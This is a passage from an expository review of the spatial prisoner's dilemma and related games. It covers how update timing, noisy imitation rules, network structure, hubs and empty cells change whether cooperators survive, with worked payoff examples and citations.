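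In most of these settings, cooperation rose as fewer players updated together. The exceptions occurred when players always or almost always copied the best neighbour. Most of the eight levels of strictness they tested were looser, so the general conclusion mainly describes other rules. For the rule of copying the best neighbour, their results agree with Huberman and Glance on the direction of the effect. Like Hauert, they used no value of T strictly inside the window on the regular grid.

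In one side experiment, players updated on a fixed schedule instead of at random. Each player updated every second, fifth or tenth round, starting from a randomly chosen round. The results were very close to those with random timing at the same average rate. The share of players who update in the same round therefore seems to matter much more than whether those players are chosen at random.

### What can be proved

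Asynchronous updating makes the model random, but some of its behaviour can still be proved. *The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating* (Duffy and Janssen, 2016) studies the weak game on a grid where each player has four neighbours, with T between 1 and 4/3 and no self-interaction. Each round starts with a list of the players who would like to switch. They take turns in random order, and scores are recalculated after every switch. A player switches on its turn only if it still has a reason to.

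A lone defector in a field of cooperators earns 4T and converts one neighbour. Each of the two defectors then earns 3T, which is less than the 4 earned by cooperators with no defecting neighbours, so the pair neither grows nor shrinks. Duffy and Janssen prove that no defector is ever isolated after the first round. From then on, no defector can earn more than 3T. A cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate therefore has the highest score in its own neighbourhood and in each of theirs, and none of the five ever switches. As a result, a patch of defectors that fits inside a square of side ℓ can never spread beyond a square of side ℓ + 4.

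Cooperators' growth is also limited. One or two cooperators among defectors die out. Three in a row always become a frozen cross of five, while three in an L shape have an even chance of forming the same cross or dying out. One of the five possible four-cell shapes always ends as a frozen cluster of five, and the others can grow much larger.

With synchronous updating, a 2×2 block on this grid grows without limit. Duffy and Janssen prove that with their random order, growth from any four-cell cluster stops with probability 1. The reason resembles that for the stalled front. A growing cluster is roughly diamond-shaped, and some of its tips are two cells wide. The two defectors facing such a tip each earn T, so whichever updates first copies a cooperator who earns 2. The other then has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, so it stays a defector. The tip is now one cell wide and cannot grow,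 because its single cooperator earns 1. Whenever the cluster is part-way through growing, it has at least a one-in-eight chance of freezing within the next three random stages.

The proof shows that the expected final number of cooperators is at most 8,919, which Duffy and Janssen say is far more than they saw in simulations. So even at low temptations, where cooperators survive under both kinds of updating, the timing of updates can determine whether a small group of cooperators takes over the grid or stops growing at a modest size.

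On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, timing makes less difference. A defector next to a cooperator earns at least T, while that cooperator earns at most 1, so no defector ever switches. The number of cooperators can therefore only fall, and it falls little when they start in long runs. If 90% of players on a very large ring cooperate at the start, the expected final share of cooperators is between 71% and 87%. If 50% cooperate at the start, it is between 6% and 25%.

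### Which results need a common clock?

In a frozen pattern, no player has a reason to switch, so the order of updating makes no difference. A 3×3 block of cooperators with T between 5/3 and 8/3 is equally stable under synchronous and asynchronous updating, and Hauert found such islands under both when 80% of players cooperated at the start. Timing can still affect how many blocks form in the first few rounds, while the players around them are switching.

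Repeating patterns are more vulnerable because they rely on several players switching strategies at the same time. For example, with eight neighbours and T below 6/5, synchronous updating produces a cycle between one defector and nine. If T is below 8/7 and players update one at a time, the first neighbour to defect cuts the original defector's payoff from 8T to 7T. No other cooperator then copies it, and the pattern freezes as a pair of defectors.

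At low temptations, cooperation stays high even when players do not all update at once, although clusters may spread less far and leave more gaps. In the window, the lasting turnover, the sensitivity to small changes and the steady share of about 30% cooperators occur only if most players update in the same round. At T = 1.83, the evidence suggests that at least roughly seven in eight players must do so.

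## What happens when copying is noisy or less strict?

The follow-the-best rule assumes that every player knows what all its neighbours earned and always copies the top earner. Real players may look at only one neighbour, misjudge its success or act by mistake, and modellers represent this by adding randomness to the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, randomness usually removes most of the advantage that a grid gives cooperators. In some games, however, a little randomness lets cooperators spread where the strict rule would stop them.

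### Three ways to copy with chance

Under the replicator rule, player i picks one neighbour j at random. If j earned more, i copies j with probability

(Πⱼ − Πᵢ) / Φ

and otherwise i keeps its strategy. Φ is the largest payoff gap the game allows, which is 8T in the weak game with eight neighbours.

Under the payoff-proportional rule, also called the Moran rule, player i chooses among itself and all its neighbours. It adopts the strategy of j with probability

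Πⱼ / (sum of the totals of i and all its neighbours)

If S is negative, modellers first add a constant to every total so that none is below zero.

Under the Fermi rule, player i again picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(Πⱼ − Πᵢ)/K))

where K measures noise. When K is close to zero, the player copies any neighbour that earned more and none that earned less. When K is very large, it tosses a coin. Many authors write β for 1/K and call it the intensity of selection. Under the Fermi and payoff-proportional rules, a player sometimes copies a neighbour that did worse, which never happens under the replicator rule.

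The cooperator from the first worked example shows how much the rules differ. It earned 7, its highest-earning cooperating neighbour earned 8, and its only defecting neighbour earned 9 at T = 1.5 and 7.8 at T = 1.3.

| Rule | Chance of defecting at T = 1.5 | Chance of defecting at T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best | 100% | 0% |
| Replicator | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Payoff-proportional | 13.0% | 11.5% |
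| Fermi with K = 1 | 11.0% | 8.6% |

Only the follow-the-best rule turns a small change in T into a complete reversal, so only it gives sharp thresholds at ratios of whole numbers. Removing the noise from the Fermi rule does not restore them. With K close to zero, the player defects whenever it picks the defector, which is one time in eight at both values of T, and the cooperator that earned 8 no longer prevents the switch.

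### Most of the benefit disappears

Hauert ran his survey of S and T under the follow-the-best, replicator and payoff-proportional rules. The more chance a rule involved, the closer the results came to those of a well-mixed population. The copying rule mattered far more than whether players updated at the same time. With four neighbours, clusters of cooperators grow under the follow-the-best rule if T < 2 + 2S, but cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma under the payoff-proportional rule.

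Frozen islands of cooperators, which often formed under the follow-the-best rule when 80% of players cooperated at the start, disappeared even under the replicator rule. In a 3×3 block of cooperators in the weak game at T = 1.7, a corner cooperator earns 3 and touches two defectors that earn 3.4 and two that earn 5.1. Under the replicator rule, it has a 4.6% chance of switching to defection each round, so at least one of the four corners switches in about one round in six. Defectors around the block sometimes switch to cooperation, but a new cooperator there earns at most 2 and is likely to switch back.

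Hauert's runs were short, which is a more serious problem for rules with chance than for the follow-the-best rule. Roca and colleagues found that rules with chance need well over 1,000 rounds to settle on a grid the size of Hauert's. In their much longer runs of the prisoner's dilemma, only the follow-the-best rule, of those they tested, raised cooperation significantly, while the replicator, payoff-proportional and Fermi rules gave cooperators almost no help. Hauert had concluded that space promotes cooperation in a small but important part of the prisoner's dilemma. The longer runs show that this conclusion depends mainly on the copying rule.

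Roca and colleagues explain the difference by how clusters help cooperators. A grid lets cooperators meet more cooperators than they would in a mixed population, but a defector with the same share of cooperating neighbours still earns more. A player that compares itself with one random neighbour often compares itself with such a defector. Under the follow-the-best rule, a cooperator at the cluster's edge keeps cooperating because it copies the high-earning cooperators one row back.

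### When a little chance helps cooperators

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, mixed two imitation rules. At each update, a player used the replicator rule with probability ρ and copied its most successful neighbour with probability 1 − ρ. The game had S = −0.7 and T = 1.1, and each of the 10,000 players had eight neighbours. Half of the players cooperated at the start. With either rule alone, everyone ended up defecting, but over a wide range of mixtures almost everyone ended up cooperating.

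A straight front in this game has the following totals:

```
8     8     8     8     8      cooperators, one row back
2.9   2.9   2.9   2.9   2.9    cooperators at the edge
3.3   3.3   3.3   3.3   3.3    defectors at the edge
0     0     0     0     0      defectors, one row back
```

If everyone follows the best, the front is stuck, because T is above S + 5/3. The replicator rule can release it in these steps:

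1. An edge cooperator picks one of the three defectors opposite and copies it, which leaves a dent in the front.
2. The defectors diagonally opposite the dent now touch only two cooperators and earn 2.2. Each also touches an edge cooperator further along that earns 2.9. If one of these defectors uses the replicator rule and picks that cooperator, it may switch, which creates a bump.
3. The edge cooperator diagonally behind the bump, on the side away from the dent, now has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6 − 1.4 = 4.6. The defector in front of that cooperator has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.4. If it follows the best, it switches.
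4. The next defector in the row is then in the same position, and the row fills. The dent closes along the way.

The replicator rule occasionally creates the irregularity, and the follow-the-best rule spreads it quickly. Because the front needs two rare switches close together, the time to reach full cooperation grows roughly as 1/ρ² when ρ is small. If players use only the replicator rule, random copying wears the front away at least as fast as the row fills.

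The condition for the third step is

6 + 2S > 4T

or 2T − S < 3. With S = 0 it becomes T < 3/2, the limit for a straight front when players update one at a time, because there too a row has to grow sideways from a single new cooperator. Chance also creates a danger for cooperators. A defector in a dent can have six cooperating neighbours and earn 6T, which is more than 8 if T is above 4/3. It then converts cooperators further inside.

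The new limit, T = (3 + S)/2, crosses the old one, T = S + 5/3, at S = −1/3 and T = 4/3. Mixing therefore helps most when a cooperator loses a lot to a defector but the defector gains little, as in the game with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1. For S closer to zero, judging from the counts, mixing seems to hurt cooperators when T is between 4/3 and the old limit. The crossing point is the donation game with a benefit four times the cost, so mixing doesn't change that game's threshold for a moving front.

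The effect of randomness on frozen clusters depends on the payoffs, which qualifies Hauert's warning that the slightest randomness would destroy them. With Axelrod's payoffs, which rescale to T = 2 and S = −0.5, a defector in a dent in the cluster earns 10 and the damage spreads. With T = 1.1 and S = −0.7, the same kind of disturbance makes the cluster grow.

Roca and colleagues also found the effect when the second rule was to copy a random neighbour regardless of its earnings, instead of the replicator rule, as long as players used that second rule rarely. It appeared under both synchronous and asynchronous updating. Near ρ = 0 the outcome depended on grid size, since at least one early cluster has to survive and grow, but above ρ = 0.2 grids of 2,500 to 40,000 players gave very similar results.

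### Random mistakes

Players can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with payoffs. *Robustness and fragility* models this by having each player usually copy the most successful player in its neighbourhood, but adopt a random strategy with a small probability. At T = 1.85 with self-interaction, inside the turbulent window, about 32% of players cooperated when there were no mistakes. That share fell to about 15% when players chose at random 4% of the time, and to about 3% when they did so 5% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining 3% came from mistakes, because half of the random choices are to cooperate, which alone makes 2.5% of players cooperators.

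Mistakes do this much damage because, in the window, a single defector inside a cluster can start an invasion. At a mistake rate of 4%, a region of fifty cooperators produces one mistaken defector per round on average. At T = 1.3, the neighbours that copy a mistaken defector soon go back to cooperating, so the damage stays local.

Mistakes can also reintroduce cooperators after a population has fallen into full defection. In the weak game without self-interaction and with T below 3/2, a 2×2 block of cooperators grows. If 5% of choices are random, each defector has a 2.5% chance of cooperating by mistake, and the chance that all four cells in a given square do so in the same round is 0.025⁴, or about 0.0000004. On an 81×81 grid, that gives one such block about every 400 rounds, so full defection is no longer permanent. *Robustness and fragility* describes two regimes at T = 1.85 when mistakes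 are rare, one mostly defectors and the other a mixture. Populations can move between them, though the wait may be extremely long.

Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle raised the problem of mistakes in 1996, and Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in the same journal with *Robustness of cooperation* (1996). *Robustness and fragility* cites that reply, among other papers, for the point that cooperation is much sturdier at lower temptations. Its own run at T = 1.3, which included 5% random choices, supports this. Both sides are right, because a few mistakes nearly end cooperation in the turbulent window but not when T is far below it.

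### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

The best-known result for copying with chance concerns the donation game, with benefit b and cost c. In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that natural selection favours cooperators if

b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours each player has. With eight neighbours, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. The counts for a straight front under the follow-the-best rule gave much lower figures.

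This result assumes death–birth updating, in which a random player dies at each step and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. It also assumes weak selection, meaning that the game adds only a small amount to a constant baseline fitness. Selection favours cooperators if a single cooperator, placed at random among N players, has a better chance of taking over the population than the 1/N it would have if the game made no difference.

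Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them than the defector does. That extra neighbour adds b to its payoff, and the cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours. Its average payoff therefore exceeds the defector's by b − kc, which is positive when b/c > k.

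The thresholds for the follow-the-best rule come from the same kind of sum. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns nb − kc, and a defector with m earns mb, so the cooperator earns more if

b/c > k / (n − m)

The figures differ because the rules compare different players:

| Players compared, with k = 8 | Lead in cooperating neighbours | Required b/c |
|---|---|---|
| Interior cooperator and edge defector at a straight front | 8 − 3 = 5 | 1.6 |
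| Edge cooperator and edge defector at a straight front | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 |
| Member of a 2×2 block and the best defector outside it | 3 − 2 = 1 | 8 |
| Average competitors under death–birth updating | 1 | 8 |

Under the follow-the-best rule, cooperators form compact blocks with flat sides, and players compare themselves with the best-placed cooperator among their neighbours. Under weak selection, copying is almost random, so clusters break into ragged pieces and the average cooperator has only one more cooperating neighbour than the average defector.

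Success also means different things under the two rules. Under death–birth updating, selection favours a lone cooperator in a population of 10,000 if its chance of taking over is even slightly above one in 10,000. Under the follow-the-best rule, the same cooperator always dies, whatever the value of b/c. A block of cooperators that survives forever without growing counts as a success under this rule, but death–birth updating on a finite network always eliminates one strategy eventually.

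Small changes in the copying rule move the threshold. If the updating player can also keep its own strategy, with a chance proportional to its fitness, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. Under birth–death updating, a player reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Selection then never favours cooperators, because the competing defector is next to the competing cooperator and benefits from it. This cancels the cooperator's advantage of one extra cooperating neighbour and leaves only the cost of cooperating.

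Ohtsuki and colleagues tested b/c > k on rings, grids and random networks of 100 and 500 players, with a million runs per setting. The ratio had to exceed k, but a ratio just above k was not always enough in small populations. The agreement improved as populations grew. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) explain in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that the derivation assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone and no triangles of linked players. The rule is therefore an approximation on a grid with eight neighbours, which has many triangles. A newer exact method, coalescent theory, works for any network but still requires weak selection. It has been used on populations of only up to about 5,000 players, whereas a laptop can simulate 160,000.

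Wang and colleagues also show that weak selection covers only a narrow range of selection strengths. They ran death–birth updating on a 100×100 grid at T = 1.7. With β = 0.01, the pattern looked like random drift and one strategy soon took over. With β = 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexisted. We can therefore infer little from the weak-selection result about populations in which players respond strongly to payoffs, and the follow-the-best rule is the extreme case of such a response.

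Roca and colleagues used similar formulas to show that weak selection leaves most prisoner's dilemmas in full defection. For random networks with eight neighbours, they give the limits as S = −1/7 and T = 8/7 under imitation, and S = −1/9 and T = 10/9 under death–birth updating. These labels appear to be swapped, since the death–birth threshold of b/c = 8 corresponds to S = −1/7 and the imitation threshold of b/c = 10 to S = −1/9.

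### Which copying rules help cooperators?

Cooperators sometimes do best with some noise. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, describe the weak game under the Fermi rule with four neighbours. The highest temptation T at which cooperators survive is greatest when the noise K is intermediate, and it falls to 1 as K approaches zero or becomes very large.

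A likely reason is that moderate noise makes small payoff gaps matter little, while large ones still have a strong effect. At T = 1.01, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3.03, just ahead of a cooperator with three. Without noise, the cooperator always copies the defector if it picks that neighbour for comparison. With K = 0.4, it does so only 52% of the time, but a neighbour that is ahead by one point is copied 92% of the time. With K = 2, that falls to 62%, and cooperators lose the benefit of their clusters.

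The limit of T = 1 at zero noise also shows how much the number of neighbours a player consults matters. Under the follow-the-best rule on the same grid, a 2×2 block of cooperators grows at any T below 2. Without noise, both rules always identify the better of two players, but a player that follows the best looks at all its neighbours, while a player under the Fermi rule looks at one.

Recent work treats this number as a variable. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) describes copying rules for group games by how many groups a player samples and how many peers the player consults in each. *When groups attract* (2026) reports that on many networks cooperation does better under death–birth updating, where all the neighbours compete to be copied, than under pairwise comparison with one random neighbour. This agrees with the contrast on the grid, though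 death–birth updating still involves chance.

Copying can also mislead when players differ in ways other than strategy. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) shows that under both the Fermi rule and a payoff-proportional reproduction rule, a player in a mixed population may adopt a strategy that gives its neighbour a high payoff but lowers its own. On a uniform grid where everyone plays the same game, players differ only in their strategies and neighbours, so only differences in their neighbours can cause this problem.

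Players may also copy one another's copying rules. Szabó and colleagues gave each player its own noise level K and let players copy a neighbour's strategy and its K in two separate draws, each with the Fermi probability. If some of the starting values of K allowed cooperators to survive, one value eventually spread to the whole population, even where cooperators and defectors still coexisted. That value was close, but not equal, to the one that produced the most cooperation. If none of the starting values allowed cooperators to survive, defectors took over, everyone earned nothing, and the values of K then spread by chance alone.

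## How does the shape of the network change the outcome?

The follow-the-best rule is the same on every network, but the number of cooperators a defector can have as neighbours varies, so each network has its own thresholds. On a ring, cooperators can never spread, while on a network with very well-connected players, a single cooperator can convert a hundred others.

### A ring

In the weak prisoner's dilemma on a ring, the totals around a boundary are:

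```
C    C    C    D    D    D
2    2    1    T    0    0
```

On a ring, the defector at the edge of a cluster outscores the cooperator it touches and never switches. The edge cooperator earns less than that defector, but when T is between 1 and 2 it copies its other neighbour, a cooperator that earns 2, so the boundary does not move. Lowering S only reduces the edge cooperator's payoff, so cooperators cannot spread on a ring in any prisoner's dilemma.

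A run of two cooperators dies out because each earns 1 and is next to a defector that earns at least T. A run of three stays unchanged because its middle player earns 2. A lone defector earns 2T and converts both its neighbours. The two outer defectors then earn T each, and defection stops spreading at three players.

These counts settle what happens from a random start. Suppose that each player initially cooperates with probability p. A run of cooperators loses one player at each end where the neighbouring defector is alone, and nothing elsewhere. Any run left with fewer than three players then dies. On a very large ring, the final share of cooperators is

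p³(3 − 2p)(1 − p + p²)²

The term p³(3 − 2p) is the chance that a player belongs to a run of at least three cooperators. Each factor of 1 − p + p² covers one end of the run. The defector at that end either has a defecting neighbour, with probability 1 − p, or is alone and the run began one player longer, with probability p². Durán and Mulet, in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, derived the same formula in expanded form and found that it fitted their simulations. If 50% of players cooperate at the start, 14% do at the end, and if 90% cooperate at the start, 72% do at the end. Both final percentages fall within the ranges that Duffy and Janssen proved for asynchronous updating.

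On a chain, runs of three or more cooperators stop changing under the follow-the-best rule, even though edge cooperators always earn less than edge defectors. *Evolutionary games on graphs* correctly describes these payoffs, but its conclusion that cooperators should die out sooner or later under any Darwinian selection rule does not hold for follow-the-best.

*More Spatial Games*, a sequel to Nowak and May's work, shows that strategies can coexist without earning the same on average. The ring also illustrates this. If runs of ten cooperators alternate with runs of ten defectors at T = 1.5, cooperators average 1.8 points and defectors 0.3, yet the number of cooperators does not grow.

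### A square grid with four neighbours

With the von Neumann neighbourhood, a cooperator at a straight front has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 + S, while the defector opposite has one and earns T. Cooperators advance if T is below 3 + S, which is true over the whole range of the weak game. At a diagonal front, players on both sides have two cooperating neighbours, so edge defectors earn 2T and edge cooperators earn 2 + 2S. The defectors never switch, because they earn more than the cooperators they touch. The cooperators don't switch either if T is below 2, because they also touch interior cooperators, which earn 4, more than the defectors' 2T.

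This reverses the pattern on the eight-neighbour grid with T just above 5/3, where diagonal edges fill in and straight ones freeze. Frozen clusters there are rectangles, while on the four-neighbour grid they have slanting sides. The smallest is a cross of five. With S = 0, the totals for the cross and the defectors around it are:

```
0    0    T    0    0
0    2T   1    2T   0
T    1    4    1    T
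0    2T   1    2T   0
0    0    T    0    0
```

The centre earns 4 and the best defectors earn 2T, so the cross stays the same when T is between 1 and 2. A negative S lowers only the arms' payoffs and doesn't change this result.

A 2×2 block again either grows or dies. Each member earns 2 + 2S and each of the eight defectors beside it earns T, so the block grows if T is below 2 + 2S. Hauert also requires S to be above −1, but this matters only when T is negative. In a prisoner's dilemma T is above 1, so growth already requires S to be above −1/2. Hauert found that clusters with only diagonal edges often formed when 80% of players cooperated at the start, and that these clusters kept cooperation going at payoffs where no 2×2 block can grow.

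In the weak game, lasting turnover occurs when T is between 4/3 and 3/2. In this range, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3T, which is more than 4, so it converts every cooperator it touches. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2T, which is less than 3, so it loses to any cooperator with three. Defectors therefore win where cooperators surround them on three sides and lose along most other edges.

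### Five regimes

Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out the four-neighbour case for the full game. They fixed R = 3 and S = 0, varied T and P, and divided the payoffs into five regimes. After rescaling to R = 1 and P = 0, their conditions reduce to these:

| Regime | Condition | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | T < 4/3 and T < 2 + 2S | Cooperators become a majority in large regions |
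| B | 4/3 < T < (3 + S)/2 | Cooperators are a minority and the pattern keeps changing |
| C | 4/3 < T < 2 and (3 + S)/2 < T < 3 + S | Cooperators survive in small clusters |
| D | Any other T below 4 | Defectors take over unless a straight front separates the two sides |
| E | T > 4 | Defectors always take over |

In the weak game, where S = 0, regime A covers T from 1 to 4/3, regime B from 4/3 to 3/2, and regime C from 3/2 to 2. The other two regimes do not occur.

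Schweitzer and colleagues tested regimes A to C on a wrapped 40×40 grid, starting from one 3×3 block of cooperators or from random patterns with 50%, 75% or 90% cooperators. The description of regime C fits their test payoffs better than it fits the weak game. For regime C they used T = 4.5 and P = 1, which rescale to T = 1.75 and S = −0.5. With these payoffs, the block grew from 9 cells to 13 and froze as a diamond. In the weak game at T = 1.75, the block's corner cooperators earn 2 instead of 1, so it grows to 21 cells in one round and keeps growing.

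The prediction for regime D is also too pessimistic. A cross of five cooperators is frozen whenever T is below 2, with payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, and this is true in part of regime D. For example, when the unscaled payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 3.5 and P = 1.2, a 3×3 block becomes the same frozen diamond of 13. Hauert's surviving clusters support this calculation. Axelrod's payoffs lie exactly on the border between regimes C and D, where the centre of a cross and the best defectors both score 12 points.

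In a further experiment, Schweitzer and colleagues placed each player in five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Each player played everyone else in each of its groups but still copied only its four nearest neighbours. With T = 3.5 and P = 0.5, a single 3×3 block of cooperators grew to 95% of the grid, compared with 52% in the ordinary game. This may be because diagonal fronts, which freeze in the ordinary game, can now advance. At such a front, an edge cooperator plays 12 of its 20 games with cooperators and earns 36, while an edge defector plays 8 with cooperators and earns 34.

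### Triangles, hexagonal grids and irregular placement

The four-neighbour grid has no triangles, meaning that no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. Roca and colleagues found that under the follow-the-best rule, this grid ended up with about as much cooperation as a random network in which everyone has four neighbours. Grids with six or eight neighbours contain many triangles, and they supported far more cooperation than random networks with the same number of links. Rewiring a few links at random hardly changed the result, as long as most triangles remained.

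Networks with similar levels of cooperation can behave differently. Durán and Mulet found no lasting turnover on random networks with four neighbours, although the four-neighbour grid has it. They could not derive the reason, but suggested that it is because random networks lack the grid's spatial correlations. With five or more neighbours, they found turnover on random networks for T between k/(k − 1) and 3/2, where k is the number of neighbours. Segovia-Martin's random network with eight neighbours is consistent with this, as it had the most changing clusters at T = 1.45.

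Nowak and Sigmund write that hexagonal grids, where each player has six neighbours, give results similar to those on square grids. This is plausible for the survival of cooperators, because at a straight front an edge cooperator earns 4 and an edge defector earns 2T, so cooperators advance for every T below 2 in the weak game.

Turbulence should be harder to start on a six-neighbour grid, however. A lone defector converts its six neighbours, each of which then touches three cooperators and earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, all six return to cooperation, because each touches a cooperator that earns 5. If T is between 5/3 and 2, the cluster stays at seven defectors, because the cooperators around it touch other cooperators that earn 6. Defectors at the corners of larger hexagonal blocks also earn only 3T, so they lack the corner advantage that drives turnover on the eight-neighbour grid. Defectors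 at sharper tips, where they touch four cooperators, can still advance when T is above 3/2. The EvoLudo site includes a request for reports of payoffs that produce kaleidoscopes on grids with six or three neighbours.

If players stand at irregular positions, the number of neighbours varies from place to place, and so do the thresholds, so a front can advance in one spot and stall in another at the same T. Patterns should therefore be more static than on a regular grid, because the turbulent window depends on the same balance between corners and sides holding everywhere. Some players may still alternate between strategies, since a few local arrangements will always favour it.

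### Hubs

Differences in the number of links matter most on networks with hubs, players who have far more neighbours than others. Suppose one hub cooperates and another defects, each has twenty neighbours, half of them cooperating, and everyone else has at most four links. The cooperating hub earns 10 and the defecting hub earns 10T, while everyone else earns at most 4T, which is below 8, so the neighbours of each hub copy it. In the next round the cooperating hub earns 20 and the defecting hub earns nothing.

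A cooperating hub thus strengthens itself, while a defecting hub destroys its own income. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes the same process and adds that the groups around hubs are more stable under rules favouring the top earners and less stable when players make mistakes.

Durán and Mulet compared random networks in which every player has six neighbours with networks in which players have six on average. Cooperation was higher on the unequal networks at every value of T they plotted. The sharp steps in cooperation also blurred, because variation in the number of neighbours creates many more payoff ratios. The number of steps grew with the size of the network. None of the unequal networks settled into a stationary state.

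In *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, Holme, Trusina and colleagues applied the rule to the contacts within two online communities, an email network, and a 34-member karate club. Players occasionally switched to the opposite strategy by mistake. On a regular grid, such mistakes cause small fluctuations. On the social networks, the share of cooperators stayed near one level for a long time, then jumped to another, with sudden spikes in between.

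Single mistakes by hubs caused the jumps, but only at the right moment. In the karate club, play alternated between two patterns around a cooperating hub and a defecting hub with 17 links. If the defecting hub cooperated by mistake during one of these patterns, the whole club cooperated in the next round, but the same mistake during the other pattern changed almost nothing.

The lasting levels also require hubs that are not linked to one another. In one online community, the ten best-connected members averaged 1.6 links to others in that group, compared with 6.0 after random rewiring. The rewired networks produced spikes but no lasting levels. When Holme and colleagues linked all the top hubs in an artificial network, the lasting levels disappeared and the spikes grew larger.

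This dependence on a few players makes results hard to reproduce. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* reports large fluctuations between runs under a version of the rule that breaks ties at random. Roca and colleagues found that, in their game, the choice between synchronous and asynchronous updating made little difference on grids but a large difference on networks with hubs.

### Summed or averaged payoffs

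The advantage of hubs depends on adding up each player's payoffs from all its neighbours. If players compare their average payoff per neighbour instead, a cooperator can never score more than 1, however many links it has. A defector whose only neighbour is a cooperating hub averages T, so the hub copies it. With summed payoffs, a hub with at least two cooperating neighbours earns more than that defector and does not copy it.

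Scale-free networks have a few hubs and many players with few links. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) moved gradually from total payoffs to payoffs averaged over each player's links. The networks' advantage for cooperators shrank steadily, and with fully averaged payoffs the results matched those on regular networks. On grids, the choice between total and average payoffs makes no difference.

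Summing payoffs suits cases where each contact brings in resources, while averaging them roughly captures the burden of maintaining many relationships. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2023) includes this burden directly by deducting points for taking part in games. Suppose that each game deducts 0.8 points and T = 1.5. A cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, 15 of them cooperating, drops from 15 points to −1. A defector with two neighbours, one of them cooperating, drops from 1.5 to −0.1 and so outscores the hub.

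### Empty cells and movement

Grids can also have empty cells. A cooperator earns nothing from an empty cell, just as it earns nothing from a defector in the weak game, but nobody can copy an empty cell. Empty cells therefore stop defection from spreading across them, although they also leave cooperators with fewer partners. If players can move into empty cells, defectors can reach new cooperators to exploit.

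Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, studied both effects on a 100×100 grid with four neighbours and T = 1.4. Each player learned which action to take by keeping a running estimate of the payoff from each available action. It usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but acted at random 15% of the time. The actions included copying the best neighbour and trying to move to an adjacent empty cell. A mobility setting determined how often such moves succeeded.

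Cooperation vanished at almost all densities and levels of mobility, except for a peak at low mobility when about 59% of cells were occupied. That density is close to the percolation threshold, where occupied cells first join into a cluster that spans the grid. Cooperators mostly chose to copy and formed clusters, while defectors mostly chose to move. When moves usually succeeded, defectors reached the clusters and broke them up.

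According to Mangold and colleagues, a 2007 study by Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon found a similar curve when all players copied their best neighbour at the same time and then moved. The 2007 study is better evidence about the follow-the-best rule, because the learning players could choose not to copy, acted one at a time and often acted at random.

Mangold and colleagues then let players persist, meaning they neither moved nor changed strategy. Cooperation rose and appeared at densities just below the threshold, where it had previously died out. Persistent cooperators settled around cooperators who copied their neighbours and shielded them from defectors. The copying players inside this barrier saw fewer high-earning defectors, so they had less reason to switch. The persistent players earned more from the cooperators beside them than they would have earned alone.

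## Does the rule help cooperation in other social dilemmas?

The prisoner's dilemma is the harshest of several games in which players gain by cooperating. In some of the others, cooperators can survive without a grid, so the rule helps only if they do better on a grid than in a well-mixed population playing the same game. With eight neighbours, the follow-the-best rule helps cooperators most in the stag hunt, where a few small clusters of them are usually enough to convert nearly everyone. It also helps in many snowdrift games, including some in which a grid harms cooperation when players copy probabilistically.

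### Four games on one map

With R = 1 and P = 0, every game is a point on a map with S on one axis and T on the other. The lines S = 0 and T = 1 divide the map into four games. If a share x of a well-mixed population cooperates, a cooperator's average payoff exceeds a defector's by

S − x(S + T − 1)

This lead is close to S when cooperators are rare and close to 1 − T when almost everyone cooperates. If those two numbers have opposite signs, the lead is zero at one share in between:

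x* = S / (S + T − 1)

| Game | Payoffs | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | S > 0, T < 1 | Everyone cooperates |
| Stag hunt | S < 0, T < 1 | Everyone cooperates if the starting share is above x*, otherwise everyone defects |
| Snowdrift | S > 0, T > 1 | The share of cooperators settles at x* |
| Prisoner's dilemma | S < 0, T > 1 | Everyone defects |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to match the other's choice. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than never getting home. Biologists also call this game hawk–dove, with doves as the cooperators. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, give yeast as an example.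 Some yeast cells release an enzyme that turns their surroundings into food, which other cells can eat without making the enzyme. But a cell with no producers nearby may do better to make its own.

### A survey of the map

Roca and colleagues simulated 1,681 games, with S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. Each of the four types of game covers a quarter of this range. They used grids with four, six and eight neighbours, and random networks with the same numbers of links. For each game they ran 100 simulations of 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Each simulation lasted 10,000 rounds, and they averaged the share of cooperators over the last 1,000.

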